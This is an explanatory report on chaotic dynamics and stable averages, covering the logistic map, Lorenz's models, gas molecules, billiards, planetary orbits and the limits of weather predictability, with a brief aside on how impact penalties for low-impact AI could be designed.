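# Chaos and stable averages: how far small differences reach in physical systems

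## Trajectories, averages and why the difference matters

Chaos is irregular behaviour in a system whose rules involve no chance. Two copies of a chaotic system that start almost alike soon differ in their details as much as two copies that started far apart. Gases, the weather and (over millions of years) the orbits of the planets behave this way. Yet the same laws of motion that make the details unpredictable also produce stable averages. The air pressure in a closed room holds steady, and July in Europe is warmer than January every year, whatever the weather was like in March.

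The state of a system is the full set of values needed to describe it at one moment. For a gas, that means the position and velocity of every molecule. The sequence of states a system passes through over time is its trajectory. Physicists often picture this in phase space, which has one axis for each variable, so that a state is a point and a trajectory is a curve. A perturbation is a small difference between two otherwise identical states. A system shows sensitive dependence if small perturbations grow until the two trajectories are no more alike than two states drawn at random.

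In many systems, friction and other losses draw trajectories from all over phase space into one limited region, called the attractor, where they stay. The invariant distribution gives the share of time the system spends in each part of the attractor under fixed conditions, and it is the same for almost all starting states in one regime. An ensemble is a set of runs of one model that differ only by a small perturbation at the start. A macroscopic variable is a quantity computed from many parts of the state, such as pressure or global mean temperature.

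### A chaotic system in one line

All of this shows up in the logistic map, a system with a single variable. The map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x), then does the same to the result, over and over. The biologist Robert May popularised it in 1976, and it often serves as a crude model of a population that grows when small and crashes when crowded. The state is one number, and the trajectory is the list of numbers that follows from it.

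The table shows two trajectories whose starting values differ by one part in ten billion. It uses the map's exact solution, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿπθ₀) with θ₀ = arcsin(√x₀)/π, to avoid the rounding errors that build up in step-by-step calculation. *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives this solution.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.3000000001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0.0000000001 |
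| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0434 | 0.00000005 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.9417 | 0.00005 |
| 25 | 0.9969 | 0.9973 | 0.0004 |
| 30 | 0.9502 | 0.9884 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.6136 | 0.1748 | 0.44 |
| 34 | 0.1957 | 0.9763 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.7556 | 0.2032 | 0.55 |

For twenty-five steps the two runs would look identical on any ordinary graph, but seven steps later they are unrelated. The differences in the last three rows are about 0.5, which is the root-mean-square difference between two values drawn at random from the map's long-run distribution. The gap cannot keep growing because both runs stay inside the interval.

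The map stretches and folds the interval from 0 to 1. It stretches the lower half, from 0 to ½, over the whole interval, and lays the upper half over the same interval in reverse. Stretching pulls neighbouring points apart. Folding keeps every value between 0 and 1 and brings distant points close together. For example, 0.2 and 0.8 both go to 0.64.

The Lyapunov exponent measures the stretching. It is the long-run average rate at which an infinitesimal perturbation grows exponentially, and its inverse is the Lyapunov time. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, write the definition with two limits, in a fixed order:

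λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the initial size of the perturbation and δ(t) is its size at time t. The limit δ₀ → 0 has to come before the limit t → ∞. In the other order, the difference would stop growing once it reached about the size of the attractor, and the formula would give zero. In practice, the growth law δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt) holds only while the difference is much smaller than the attractor.

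In the logistic map, each step multiplies a small difference by the slope of the curve, whose size is |4−8x|. Near 0 and 1 that factor is almost 4. Between 0.375 and 0.625, where a long trajectory spends about 16% of its steps, the factor is below 1 and the difference shrinks. The logarithm of the factor averages ln 2, or about 0.693, for almost every starting value. A small difference therefore doubles at each step on average, and 10⁻¹⁰ doubled 33 times is about 0.86.

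Thirty-three is typical, and individual pairs scatter around it. At step 20, pure doubling would give a difference of 0.0001, twice what the table shows. *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* describes this scatter. Exponents measured over a limited number of steps spread around ln 2, and the spread narrows with more steps.

Better measurement extends a forecast only slightly. If a forecaster can tolerate an error Δ, the forecast lasts for roughly (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), again provided that both errors are small. For the logistic map, each extra correct decimal digit in the starting value adds about 3.3 steps, so a millionfold improvement in measurement adds about 20.

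### What happens to the average

The average fares much better. Run the map for a long time from almost any start, make a histogram of the values, and the histogram approaches one fixed curve, the invariant density:

ρ(x) = 1/(π√(x(1−x)))

The curve is high at both ends and low in the middle. About a fifth of all values fall below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9, while only 6% fall between 0.45 and 0.55. Zanette and Samengo (2024), in *The Emergence of the Normal Distribution in Deterministic Chaotic Maps*, give the mean as ½ and the variance as 1/8, so a single value typically differs from the mean by about 0.35.

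An ensemble of trajectories also produces this curve, the invariant density. If 10,000 starting values are scattered at random within 10⁻¹⁰ of 0.3, they stay close together for the first 25 steps, and a forecast from any one of them serves for all. By step 40, stretching and folding have spread them across the whole interval in the proportions given by the invariant density. *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence* (2024) proves that any starting distribution with a density converges to the invariant density. The stretching and folding that make the forecast of a single run fail therefore also make the ensemble's statistics independent of where it started.

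How steady is an average over a finite run? That depends on whether successive values tend to err on the same side. In the logistic map they don't, and the reason is a symmetry. The values x and 1−x lie equally far from ½ on opposite sides, they are equally common, and they have the same successor. Whatever comes next is therefore equally likely to have followed a value above ½ or one below it by the same amount. The correlation between a value and its successor is exactly zero, and so is its correlation with every later value, since all of those depend on the successor alone. (The values are still not independent. Each one fixes the next completely.)

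Because successive values are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the average of N successive values has a variance of 1/(8N). For N = 10,000 the standard deviation is √(1/80,000), or about 0.0035, so roughly two-thirds of starting values give an average within 0.0035 of ½. For a million steps the standard deviation falls to about 0.00035.

The perturbation in the table does change the average. Over 10,000 steps, runs with and without it typically end up with averages about 0.005 apart. But two runs from unrelated starts differ by the same amount, and the size of the perturbation has almost no effect on this difference once it has had thirty-odd steps to grow. In this subject, "stable" nearly always means that the average changes by a calculable amount, which shrinks as the average includes more values.

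The logistic map flatters the argument in one respect, because most chaotic systems do have correlations between successive values. The general formula for the variance of a long sum, which physicists know as the Green–Kubo formula, is

σₛ² = σₓ² + 2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

where σₓ² is the variance of a single value, cₖ is the covariance between values k steps apart, and σₛ² takes the place of 1/8 in the calculation above. Zanette and Samengo work it out for a close relative, the map that doubles a number and drops the whole part. There the correlations are positive and raise the variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so an average needs three times as many steps for the same precision as it would with independent draws. Positive correlations of this sort slow down the cancelling of errors without preventing it. If they die away too slowly the sum in the formula may not converge at all. *Central limit behavior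 of deterministic dynamical systems* identifies a critical setting of the logistic map at which the mixing is too weak and the usual bell-curve law for sums breaks down.

Some starting values are exceptions. A trajectory that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so its average is also 0.75. Infinitely many such values exist, but together they take up no length on the interval, and almost any perturbation moves a trajectory off them. Statements about invariant distributions are therefore qualified with "almost all".

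A coarse description can still be unpredictable. Whether x lies above ½ at step 100 is about as coarse a question as one can ask of the map, yet the answer is as unpredictable as the state itself. A macroscopic variable is steady because it combines a large number of loosely related contributions, which are values at different times in the map and molecules at a single moment in a gas.

### Lorenz's model of 1963

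Accounts of modern chaos research usually start with Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the early 1960s, according to a history from the American Physical Society, he had built a simplified weather model from twelve equations, and his computer simulated a day of weather every minute. The simulated weather never repeated itself exactly. He cut the number of equations to three for the paper that made this behavior famous.

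Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, took a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top, so that it turns over in rolls. X stands for the strength of the overturning and Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, while Z measures how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

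The number 28 sets the strength of the heating. It is slightly above 24.74, the value at which steady overturning becomes unstable in these equations. Each step of Lorenz's model took about one second to compute. After an early lurch, the flow oscillated around steady overturning, with slowly growing swings, until about step 1,650. It then switched direction at seemingly irregular intervals, although the heating stayed constant.

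The model shows how an attractor and sensitive dependence can coexist. Lorenz calculated that a small blob of starting states shrinks to 0.00007 of its volume in one typical circuit of about 70 steps. The blob flattens into a sheet, thinning in one direction while stretching in another, so the distance between two states can grow even as the volume around them vanishes. The trajectories end up on an infinite stack of surfaces with no volume.

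He also noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost determines the height of the next. A plot of one against the other looks like a tent. Lorenz replaced it with an idealised rule on numbers M between 0 and 1, where M becomes 2M if it is below ½ and 2−2M if it is above. Under that rule an error doubles at every step. This tent map is the logistic map in different coordinates, so the one-line example above is a reasonable simplified version of what Lorenz found in his fluid model.

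Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out that the word "chaos" does not occur in Lorenz's paper. Lorenz was also cautious about his conclusions on the model, which rested on a finite stretch of numerical solution that he considered strong evidence but not proof. He concluded that precise forecasts of the atmosphere in the sufficiently distant future were impossible without exact knowledge of the present, but he couldn't say how distant: "conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries."

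Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, warns that the three equations may not show how limited forecasts of the real atmosphere are. In that model, as in the logistic map, an accurate enough starting measurement allows a forecast of any length. Lorenz suggested in 1969 that this may not be true of the atmosphere.

### Two kinds of prediction

The 1963 paper opens with the remark that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly even though its details do not. In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) developed this into a distinction that climate scientists still use between weather, the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, and climate, the statistics of an ensemble of many such states. Climate predictions can then be of two kinds. The first kind concerns how the statistics change over time, such as whether the next century will be colder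 than this one. The second kind concerns how the statistics depend on the conditions, and Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Later writers have widened the first kind to cover any forecast that starts from a known state, including tomorrow's weather, and this report uses the terms in that wider sense. For the logistic map, finding x at step 20 from its value at step 0 is a problem of the first kind. Finding the long-run average from the rule alone is a problem of the second kind and needs no starting value. That average does depend on the number 4 in the rule. If it is replaced with 2.5, almost every trajectory settles on 0.6, according to a formula in *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025). Such a lasting change in the conditions or equations is called a forcing, and it changes the averages in a way that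 no nudge to x can.

Lorenz concluded that the easier a climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. Suppose the ocean surface drifts slowly between warm and cool patterns. Knowing today's pattern then helps predict next year's. But a simulated year or decade does not represent the long run, so a modeller who wants long-run statistics has to simulate a much longer period. The correlation term in the Green–Kubo formula describes this effect, and it is large in such a system. Lorenz also allowed that a system might have more than one possible set of long-run statistics under the same conditions, in which case the averages would depend on the starting state.

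The difference between trajectories and averages has practical importance for designers of low-impact AI. One of their proposals is to subtract an impact penalty from an AI system's objective in proportion to how much the system changes the world. If the penalty measured changes in the detailed state of the world, it would be near its maximum whether the system did something terrible or nothing at all, because merely switching the system on would stir some air and in time rearrange the weather. Designers therefore need to base the penalty on variables that do not change merely because the system was switched on.

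## Exponential divergence in gases, pinball and planetary orbits

In the logistic map, an error doubles on average with each step. Real systems differ in how much they multiply an error and how often, which determines how far ahead anyone can forecast them.

The horizon of a forecast, meaning how long it lasts, follows from the growth law given earlier. An error δ₀e^(λt) reaches the tolerance Δ at the time

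T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon depends on the starting error only through its logarithm. Dividing the error by a thousand therefore adds ln(1000)/λ, or 6.9 Lyapunov times, to the horizon, whether the old error was a kilometre or a nanometre. Givental (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics*. If a 1,000 km error in an asteroid's position grows to the distance between Earth and Sun in ten years, an error of 10⁻³⁵ m reaches that distance in less than a hundred years. Reducing the starting error by 41 powers of ten makes the forecast last about nine times as long.

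In the atmosphere, the growth rate depends on the size of the error, as the next section explains. When separate collisions cause the growth, it is easier to count the collisions. If each one multiplies an error by A, a forecast with initial error δ₀ stays within the tolerance Δ for ln(Δ/δ₀)/ln A collisions.

### A molecule in air

Air molecules can be treated as hard balls with a diameter d of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m, moving at a speed v of about 500 m/s. A molecule hits any other whose centre comes within d of its own, so in a time t it sweeps out a tube of volume πd²vt. Givental multiplies this volume by the number of molecules per cubic metre and gets about five billion collisions a second, or one every 0.2 nanoseconds. Between collisions, the molecule travels a free path l of about 10⁻⁷ m.

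If a molecule leaves a collision with its direction off by a tiny angle δθ, it drifts sideways by l × δθ before the next collision and strikes the next molecule at a slightly different point. Because the surface is curved, it faces a slightly different way there, which changes the rebound angle by roughly l × δθ/d. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by l/d, or about 300.

Twelve collisions multiply an error in a molecule's direction by 300¹², about 5 × 10²⁹. An error of 10⁻³⁰ radians becomes half a radian, about 30 degrees, and the molecule then misses the one it would have hit next. The twelve collisions take 2.4 nanoseconds. Measuring the starting direction a thousand times more accurately would delay the miss by only one collision, or slightly more.

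The factor of 300 is an average over flights of very different lengths, and Givental thinks the effective value is several times smaller. Short flights amplify the error less, and an occasional collision reduces it. With his cautious factor of 10, the same error takes 30 collisions and 6 nanoseconds to develop.

### Borel's gram and Berry's electron

No container keeps out gravity, so even a perfectly sealed gas is influenced from outside. In 1914 the French mathematician Émile Borel pointed out that moving one gram of matter by one centimetre, far outside the solar system, would put the molecules of a gas on Earth on completely different paths in well under a second. *One flight over the quantum chromodynamics. Part Two* (2018) recalls that Henri Poincaré already knew how collisions amplify a small deviation, an idea Borel drew on.

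Borel's claim can be checked with the numbers above, using only the difference in pull between neighbouring molecules. A distant mass pulls all the molecules and their container almost equally, and a pull that moves everything together changes no collision. Suppose the gram is on Sirius, 8.6 light years away. Moving it one centimetre changes the difference in pull between two molecules one free path apart by about 10⁻⁸⁹ m/s². Over one flight, this shifts them by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ m relative to each other, which alters the next rebound by somewhat less than 10⁻⁹⁹ radians. At a factor of 300 per collision, this grows to about one radian after about 40 collisions, or 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with Borel's "well under a second".

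The British physicist Michael Berry made the best-known version of this calculation in 1978, citing the Soviet physicist Boris Chirikov. He replaced the gram with a single electron at the edge of the visible universe and asked how soon leaving out its gravity would spoil a prediction. For an electron ten billion light years away, the first error is about 10⁻¹³⁵ radians, and a molecule's direction becomes completely unpredictable after 55 collisions, or 11 nanoseconds.

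Other estimates are similar. Hammett, in a note at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, gives about 60 collisions and cites an exercise in a textbook by Padmanabhan. Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, gives about 50 for the electron and about 30 for a butterfly that moves its wing by a centimetre in the Andromeda galaxy. His butterfly calculation uses the whole change in pull on one molecule, and using the difference in that change between neighbouring molecules adds about ten collisions. The results agree so well because the count depends on the logarithm of the inputs, so an input that is wrong by a factor of a million changes the count by only two or three.

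These calculations treat molecules as classical balls, but real molecules are quantum objects. A nitrogen molecule at room temperature has a wavelength of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ m, a tenth of its diameter, so its direction after one collision is uncertain by roughly a tenth of a radian. After one more collision, a classical path no longer describes its motion, long before the electron could have a noticeable effect. Borel and Berry showed how strongly collisions amplify small differences, but their examples don't provide a way to influence a gas from Andromeda.

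*Irreversible behaviour of a gas owing to Unruh radiation* (2023) examines the effect of the faint radiation that quantum theory predicts for accelerating bodies, a disturbance that isolating the gas could not remove. It finds that nitrogen becomes unpredictable after 34 collisions, which it estimates take about a nanosecond. At Givental's collision rate, they would take closer to seven nanoseconds. The paper notes that the standard result for this radiation does not strictly apply to such brief accelerations.

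### Billiards and pinball

A flat cushion doesn't change the size of an error in direction, so two balls that arrive one degree apart leave one degree apart. Round obstacles enlarge the error for the same reason that molecules do.

Givental simulated the simplest case, Sinai's billiard, which is a square table with 4 m sides and a fixed disk of 1 m radius in the middle. The ball is a point that moves at 20 m/s without friction. He ran the simulation twice from exactly the same start, but made the disk 10⁻³⁵ m larger the second time. That is the Planck length, below which many physicists doubt that distance means anything. The two paths visibly separated within nine seconds, between the 29th and 30th bounce off the disk, so each of those bounces multiplied the difference by about 15.

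A mathematician can compensate for this kind of error growth by carrying more digits. A comment under the blog post *Nudge for reals* (2021) recalls a contest problem about a ray of light that bounces among round mirrors, one at every point of a grid. Many entrants found the ray's correct position because they had an exact starting point and exact mirrors, which nobody has on a real table.

Real balls also roll to a stop long before the 30th bounce, so the practical limits come sooner and have simpler causes. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool describe a chain of snooker balls spaced about a metre apart, each knocked into the next, with a 100 kg referee standing nearby. The referee's gravity pulls the cue ball a few billionths of a metre off line. Each impact then multiplies the offset by about 50, the distance between balls divided by a ball's diameter. At that rate, the offset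 reaches a ball's diameter at about the fifth impact, and the chain breaks.

Berry made a similar estimate. Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007) repeats it as Nassim Taleb told it in *The Black Swan*, where predicting the ninth impact requires accounting for the gravity of a person beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. The 56 was probably a count of molecular collisions that was applied to billiard balls in the retelling. It is almost exactly the figure worked out above for the electron, and Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* also connects Berry's electron with molecules.

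A shot's sensitivity to aim depends heavily on the layout. *One Shot, Twenty-One Balls* (Kantor, 2026) proves with computer assistance that a single stroke can pocket all twenty-one object balls in an idealised game of snooker. In one layout, where the balls mostly clip each other in thin cuts, the player has to aim within a window about 10⁻⁴² radians wide, though the speed can be anything from about 9.3 to 12 m/s because the paths do not depend on it. In another, the cue ball hits twelve balls directly and those knock in the other nine. The window there is at least 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ radians wide, because an error in aim has few steps in which to grow.

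Pinball lies between gases and planetary orbits. If each bumper multiplies an error by five, a plausible figure for that spacing, an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to a centimetre in three bounces. Even an error the width of an atom takes only eleven or twelve. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accordingly concludes that no player, however clever, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Good players get round this limit by keeping the ball in the parts of the machine where they can control it, as a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes. Bringing the ball to rest on a raised flipper removes the accumulated error before the next shot.

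### Planets

Gravity amplifies errors just as collisions do, but without any contact. *Chaotic motion of three-body problem* (2013) followed three bodies under gravity alone from starting positions that differed by 10⁻⁶⁰, and their orbits still became visibly different.

Divergence can be slow even when each encounter amplifies errors by a large factor. Givental estimates that an interstellar comet such as 3I/ATLAS, which recently passed the Sun, amplifies an error about 10¹⁵-fold from one such encounter with a star to the next. But at its speed of 60 km/s, those encounters would come more than a hundred trillion years apart. By contrast, the planets pull on each other weakly but continuously.

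The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated the result in 1989, in *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System*. He averaged out the motion of the planets along their orbits and computed how the shapes and tilts of the orbits change over 200 million years. For the inner planets he found a Lyapunov time of about five million years. An error of 15 m in the Earth's position therefore grows to about 330 km in 50 million years. After 115 million years it is as large as the distance to the Sun, and nobody can predict where the Earth will be on its orbit. Measuring the Earth's initial position to within 15 mm would extend this limit by only about 35 million years.

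Chaos of this kind need not be dangerous, because a planet's position can be unpredictable even when its orbit is safe. To find out whether the orbits themselves survive, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years for *Existence of collisional trajectories of Mercury, Mars and Venus with the Earth* (2009). The starting size of Mercury's orbit differed by 0.38 mm between neighbouring runs and by less than a metre across the whole set, so all the runs agreed with observations. In about 1% of runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of those runs, the disruption spread to the other inner planets after about 3.3 billion years, making a collision with the Earth possible.

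Nobody can tell which of those 2,501 futures is ours. The 1% figure is much more reliable than any single run, but it depends on the physical laws in the model. When Laskar and Gastineau left out general relativity, Mercury's orbit became dangerously elongated in more than half of a smaller set of runs. Relativity makes Mercury's ellipse turn slightly faster, which helps keep its rate of turning from matching that of a slow cycle in Jupiter's orbit.

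Those runs treated the solar system as isolated, but later work includes passing stars. *On the long-term stability of the Solar System in the presence of weak perturbations from stellar flybys* (Garett Brown and Hanno Rein, 2022) found that a passing star could raise the odds of disruption about tenfold by changing the size of Neptune's orbit by only 0.1%. The disturbance spreads from the outer planets to the inner ones. *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate and the Solar System's Orbital Evolution* (Nathan Kaib and Sean Raymond, 2024) found that such stars shorten by about 10% the period over which astronomers can reconstruct the Earth's past orbit. The Sun-like star HD 7977 may have passed close enough 2.8 million years ago to change the reconstruction for times before about 50 million years ago.

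The table's horizons for the brain and the Earth's mantle rely on AI Impacts, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the other systems. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of chaotic neurons at less than a second and concludes that even a near-perfect copy of a brain would stop predicting the original within a second. By the horizon formula, a copy accurate to one part in a thousand would keep predicting it for about seven Lyapunov times, so the conclusion holds only if the Lyapunov time is closer to a seventh of a second.

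| System | Lyapunov time | Error at the start | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule in air | 0.04 nanoseconds | 10⁻³⁰ radians | 2.4 nanoseconds |
| Molecule in air | 0.04 nanoseconds | gravity of one electron at the edge of the visible universe | 11 nanoseconds |
| Chaotic neurons | under a second | small errors in a copy | about a second |
| Sinai's billiard at 20 m/s | 0.1 seconds | 10⁻³⁵ m | 9 seconds |
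| Weather | depends on the size of the error | today's measurements | about 10 days |
| Tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion | about a month | 1 degree | about 4 months |
| Flow in the Earth's mantle | probably 100,000 years or more | unknown | unknown |
| Inner planets | 5 million years | 15 m | about 115 million years |

### What chaos leaves alone

Even in a gas, most of this growth is confined to certain directions in phase space. For every direction in which errors grow, there is another in which they shrink at the same rate. Errors in conserved quantities stay the same size. Collisions transfer energy between molecules without changing the total, so if two otherwise identical gases differ by a billionth in total energy, they still differ by a billionth after every molecule has changed course. In Sinai's billiard, the ball's speed stays constant even though its direction becomes unpredictable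 within seconds.

Regular, repeating motion also escapes exponential divergence. An error in the frequency of an oscillation makes the forecast drift in proportion to time, so a measurement a thousand times more precise gives a forecast that lasts a thousand times as long. Givental calculates that a frequency error of 10⁻³⁵ per second would still be negligible after the age of the universe. Some motion in the solar system is nearly this regular. The Earth's orbit becomes more and less elongated in a cycle of 405,000 years, driven mainly by Venus and Jupiter. Geologists find this cycle in rocks more than 200 million years old, and it has stayed regular for longer than anyone can compute the Earth's position.

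Friction goes further and removes errors. The Moon's rotation is the standard example. Earth's gravity stretches the Moon slightly along the line between them. When the young Moon still spun faster than it orbited, this bulge had to keep moving through the rock, but internal friction delayed it, so the rotation carried it a little ahead of the line to Earth. Earth pulled harder on the near side of the bulge than on the far side, which twisted the Moon against its spin and slowed it. The slowing stopped when the Moon turned exactly once per orbit, and it has kept the same face towards us since.

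This state corrects small disturbances. Let ψ be the angle between the Moon's long axis and the line to Earth. For a circular orbit,

d²ψ/dt² = −½ω² sin 2ψ − 2γ dψ/dt

The first term on the right pulls the axis back into line, and the second is friction. For small angles this is the equation of a damped pendulum. With weak friction the Moon swings back and forth about once every three years, and the size of the swings shrinks as e^(−γt). Errors shrink in the same way, so they never reach the tolerance and there is no horizon to calculate. In 200 million years the Earth could be anywhere on its orbit, but the same side of the Moon will almost certainly still face it.

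The Moon's orientation is stable only against small disturbances. The equation also gives a second stable orientation, half a turn away, with the far side facing Earth, and a large enough asteroid impact could have knocked the Moon from one to the other.

Saturn's moon Hyperion has an irregular shape and a rather elongated orbit, and tides have slowed its spin as they slowed the Moon's. But Jack Wisdom, Stanton Peale and François Mignard calculated in *The chaotic rotation of Hyperion* (1984) that its shape and orbit leave it no stable way to keep one face towards Saturn. They predicted that it would tumble chaotically, and later observations of its changing brightness supported this prediction.

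## How small disturbances grow into different weather

Small errors in the weather grow at many different rates, whereas one typical rate describes their growth in a gas, on a billiard table or among the inner planets. In 1972 Lorenz gave a talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. As Palmer recalls the reasoning, an error in the position or strength of a low-pressure system doubles in about three days, an error in one of its clouds doubles sooner, and an error in an eddy inside the cloud doubles sooner still. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle, 2026) gives a doubling time of a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm.

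The right rate to use in the horizon formula therefore depends on how large the error already is.

### Eddies within eddies

Wind is usually turbulent, meaning it contains swirls, or eddies, of many sizes. Large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass their energy to them. In the smallest eddies, viscosity (the air's internal friction) turns the motion into heat.

In 1941 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov worked out how fast eddies of each size move. He assumed that between the largest and smallest eddies, the speed u depends only on the size ℓ and on ε, the energy that each kilogram of air passes down per second. The only combination with the units of a speed is (εℓ)^(1/3). The turnover time, in which an eddy moves about its own width, is then

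τ = ℓ/u = ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

An eddy a thousandth the size of another turns over a hundred times as fast.

Valadão and colleagues take as an ordinary case a wind of 10 m/s with eddies a kilometre across. Here ε is about U³/L, or 1 watt per kilogram, and the formulas give these values:

| Eddy size | Typical speed | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 10 m/s | 100 s |
| 100 m | 4.6 m/s | 22 s |
| 10 m | 2.2 m/s | 4.6 s |
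| 1 m | 1 m/s | 1 s |
| 1 cm | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 s |
| 0.24 mm (smallest) | 0.06 m/s | 0.004 s |

The last row follows from the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, which measures how weak viscosity is compared with the flow. Here ν is the viscosity of air, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, and Re is about 7 × 10⁸. The largest eddies are larger than the smallest by a factor of Re^(3/4), or about four million.

The Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate of infinitesimal errors, which grow fastest in the smallest eddies. The physicist David Ruelle therefore suggested that it is about one over the turnover time of those eddies, or 260 per second here. If an error of 1 mm/s kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10 m/s in 0.04 seconds, and kilometre-wide gusts would become unpredictable before the air had moved half a metre.

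The exponential growth ends when the error reaches about 6 cm/s. By then the smallest eddies in the two runs are unrelated, so the difference between them can't grow further. The error can keep growing only in larger eddies, which are slower.

In principle, a forecaster could gain time by reducing the starting error far below 6 cm/s, which would make the exponential stage last longer. Gaining even 100 seconds, one turnover time of the largest eddies, would require a starting error about 10¹¹²⁰⁰ times smaller than 6 cm/s.

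### Lorenz's claim of 1969

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that a forecaster can predict some fluid systems as far ahead as desired by making the starting error small enough, but that in others, two nearly identical states become as different as two random states within a fixed time. According to the abstract, this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". He placed the atmosphere in the second group.

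The meteorologist Douglas Lilly gave an argument for this that fits in a few lines. An error confined to eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in about one turnover time. Since τ is proportional to ℓ^(2/3), each halving of the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If the largest eddies turn over in a time T₀, an error that starts at infinitely small scales reaches them after

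T₀(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₀/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 T₀

For the kilometre-wide eddies in the table, that is about 270 seconds. An error that starts in eddies 125 m across takes about 228 seconds to reach them, and one that starts in eddies a metre across takes about 269. If we knew everything larger than a metre perfectly, knowing all the smaller scales too would therefore add less than two seconds of predictability. The usual account of Lorenz's own calculation similarly attributes almost none of the prediction horizon to scales below 38 m. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) re-examines this mechanism.

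Palmer applies the sum to weather models, which divide the air into boxes and treat each box as uniform. Suppose that this simplification is a model's only source of error, and that the model forecasts low-pressure systems seven days ahead. If halving the size of the boxes adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75 days, and so on, then infinitely many halvings extend the forecast to only fourteen days.

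Lorenz reached his result with a numerical model, which Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019) rebuilt and reran in *Atmospheric predictability*. He divided the motion into scales, each covering a factor of two in size, and calculated how error energy at each scale feeds error at the others. Once the error at one scale had saturated, he stopped solving for it and treated it as a constant source of error for the remaining scales. The gaps between the saturation times of successive scales shrank by a factor of 2^(2/3) each time the scale halved, as in Lilly's sum.

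### When the sum converges

The convergence depends on how much of the wind's energy is in small eddies. Physicists describe this with the energy spectrum E(k), where the wavenumber k is large for small eddies. An eddy's squared speed is about kE(k), so its turnover time is about (k³E(k))^(−1/2). For a spectrum E(k) = Ak⁻ⁿ, *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's time scale as

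τ(k) = A^(−1/2) k^((n−3)/2)

Kolmogorov's speeds correspond to n = 5/3. The borderline is n = 3, where k drops out of the formula and eddies of every size take equally long to turn over.

| Spectrum | Turnover time after each halving of size | Time from infinitely small scales to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | × 0.63 | 2.7 T₀ |
| k^(−7/3) | × 0.79 | 4.8 T₀ |
| k⁻³ | × 1 | no limit |

With a k⁻³ spectrum, each halving of the error's scale adds another full T₀ to the forecast horizon. The horizon then grows with the logarithm of the improvement, as it does for colliding molecules, so a precise enough measurement allows a forecast of any length.

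The atmosphere's energy spectrum roughly follows k⁻³ for the largest weather systems. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) reports that observations are closer to k^(−5/3) below about 1,000 km. The series converges because of the spectrum at these smaller scales, regardless of the spectrum at larger ones.

Lorenz used equations for a two-dimensional fluid, which naturally produce a k⁻³ spectrum, but imposed a k^(−5/3) spectrum on them, a well-known weakness of his model. Richard Rotunno and Chris Snyder discuss this weakness in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008) and find that the slope of the spectrum affects the horizon much more than the choice of equations does, so Lorenz's conclusion holds despite the mismatch. However, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in a two-dimensional fluid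 without viscosity, the full interaction of many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

The borderline case, a k⁻³ spectrum, is also unsettled. Lorenz never ran it, but inferred from the two shallower spectra that the horizon would have no limit. When Leung and colleagues ran his model at that slope, the saturation time fell by about 3% with each halving of scale, so the gaps between successive saturation times still shrank slightly at smaller scales. In a full simulation of the two-dimensional flow, the saturation time fell by about 15% per halving, though the relevant range covered only four or five halvings. Both results suggest a finite horizon, and their disagreement with Lorenz remains unexplained.

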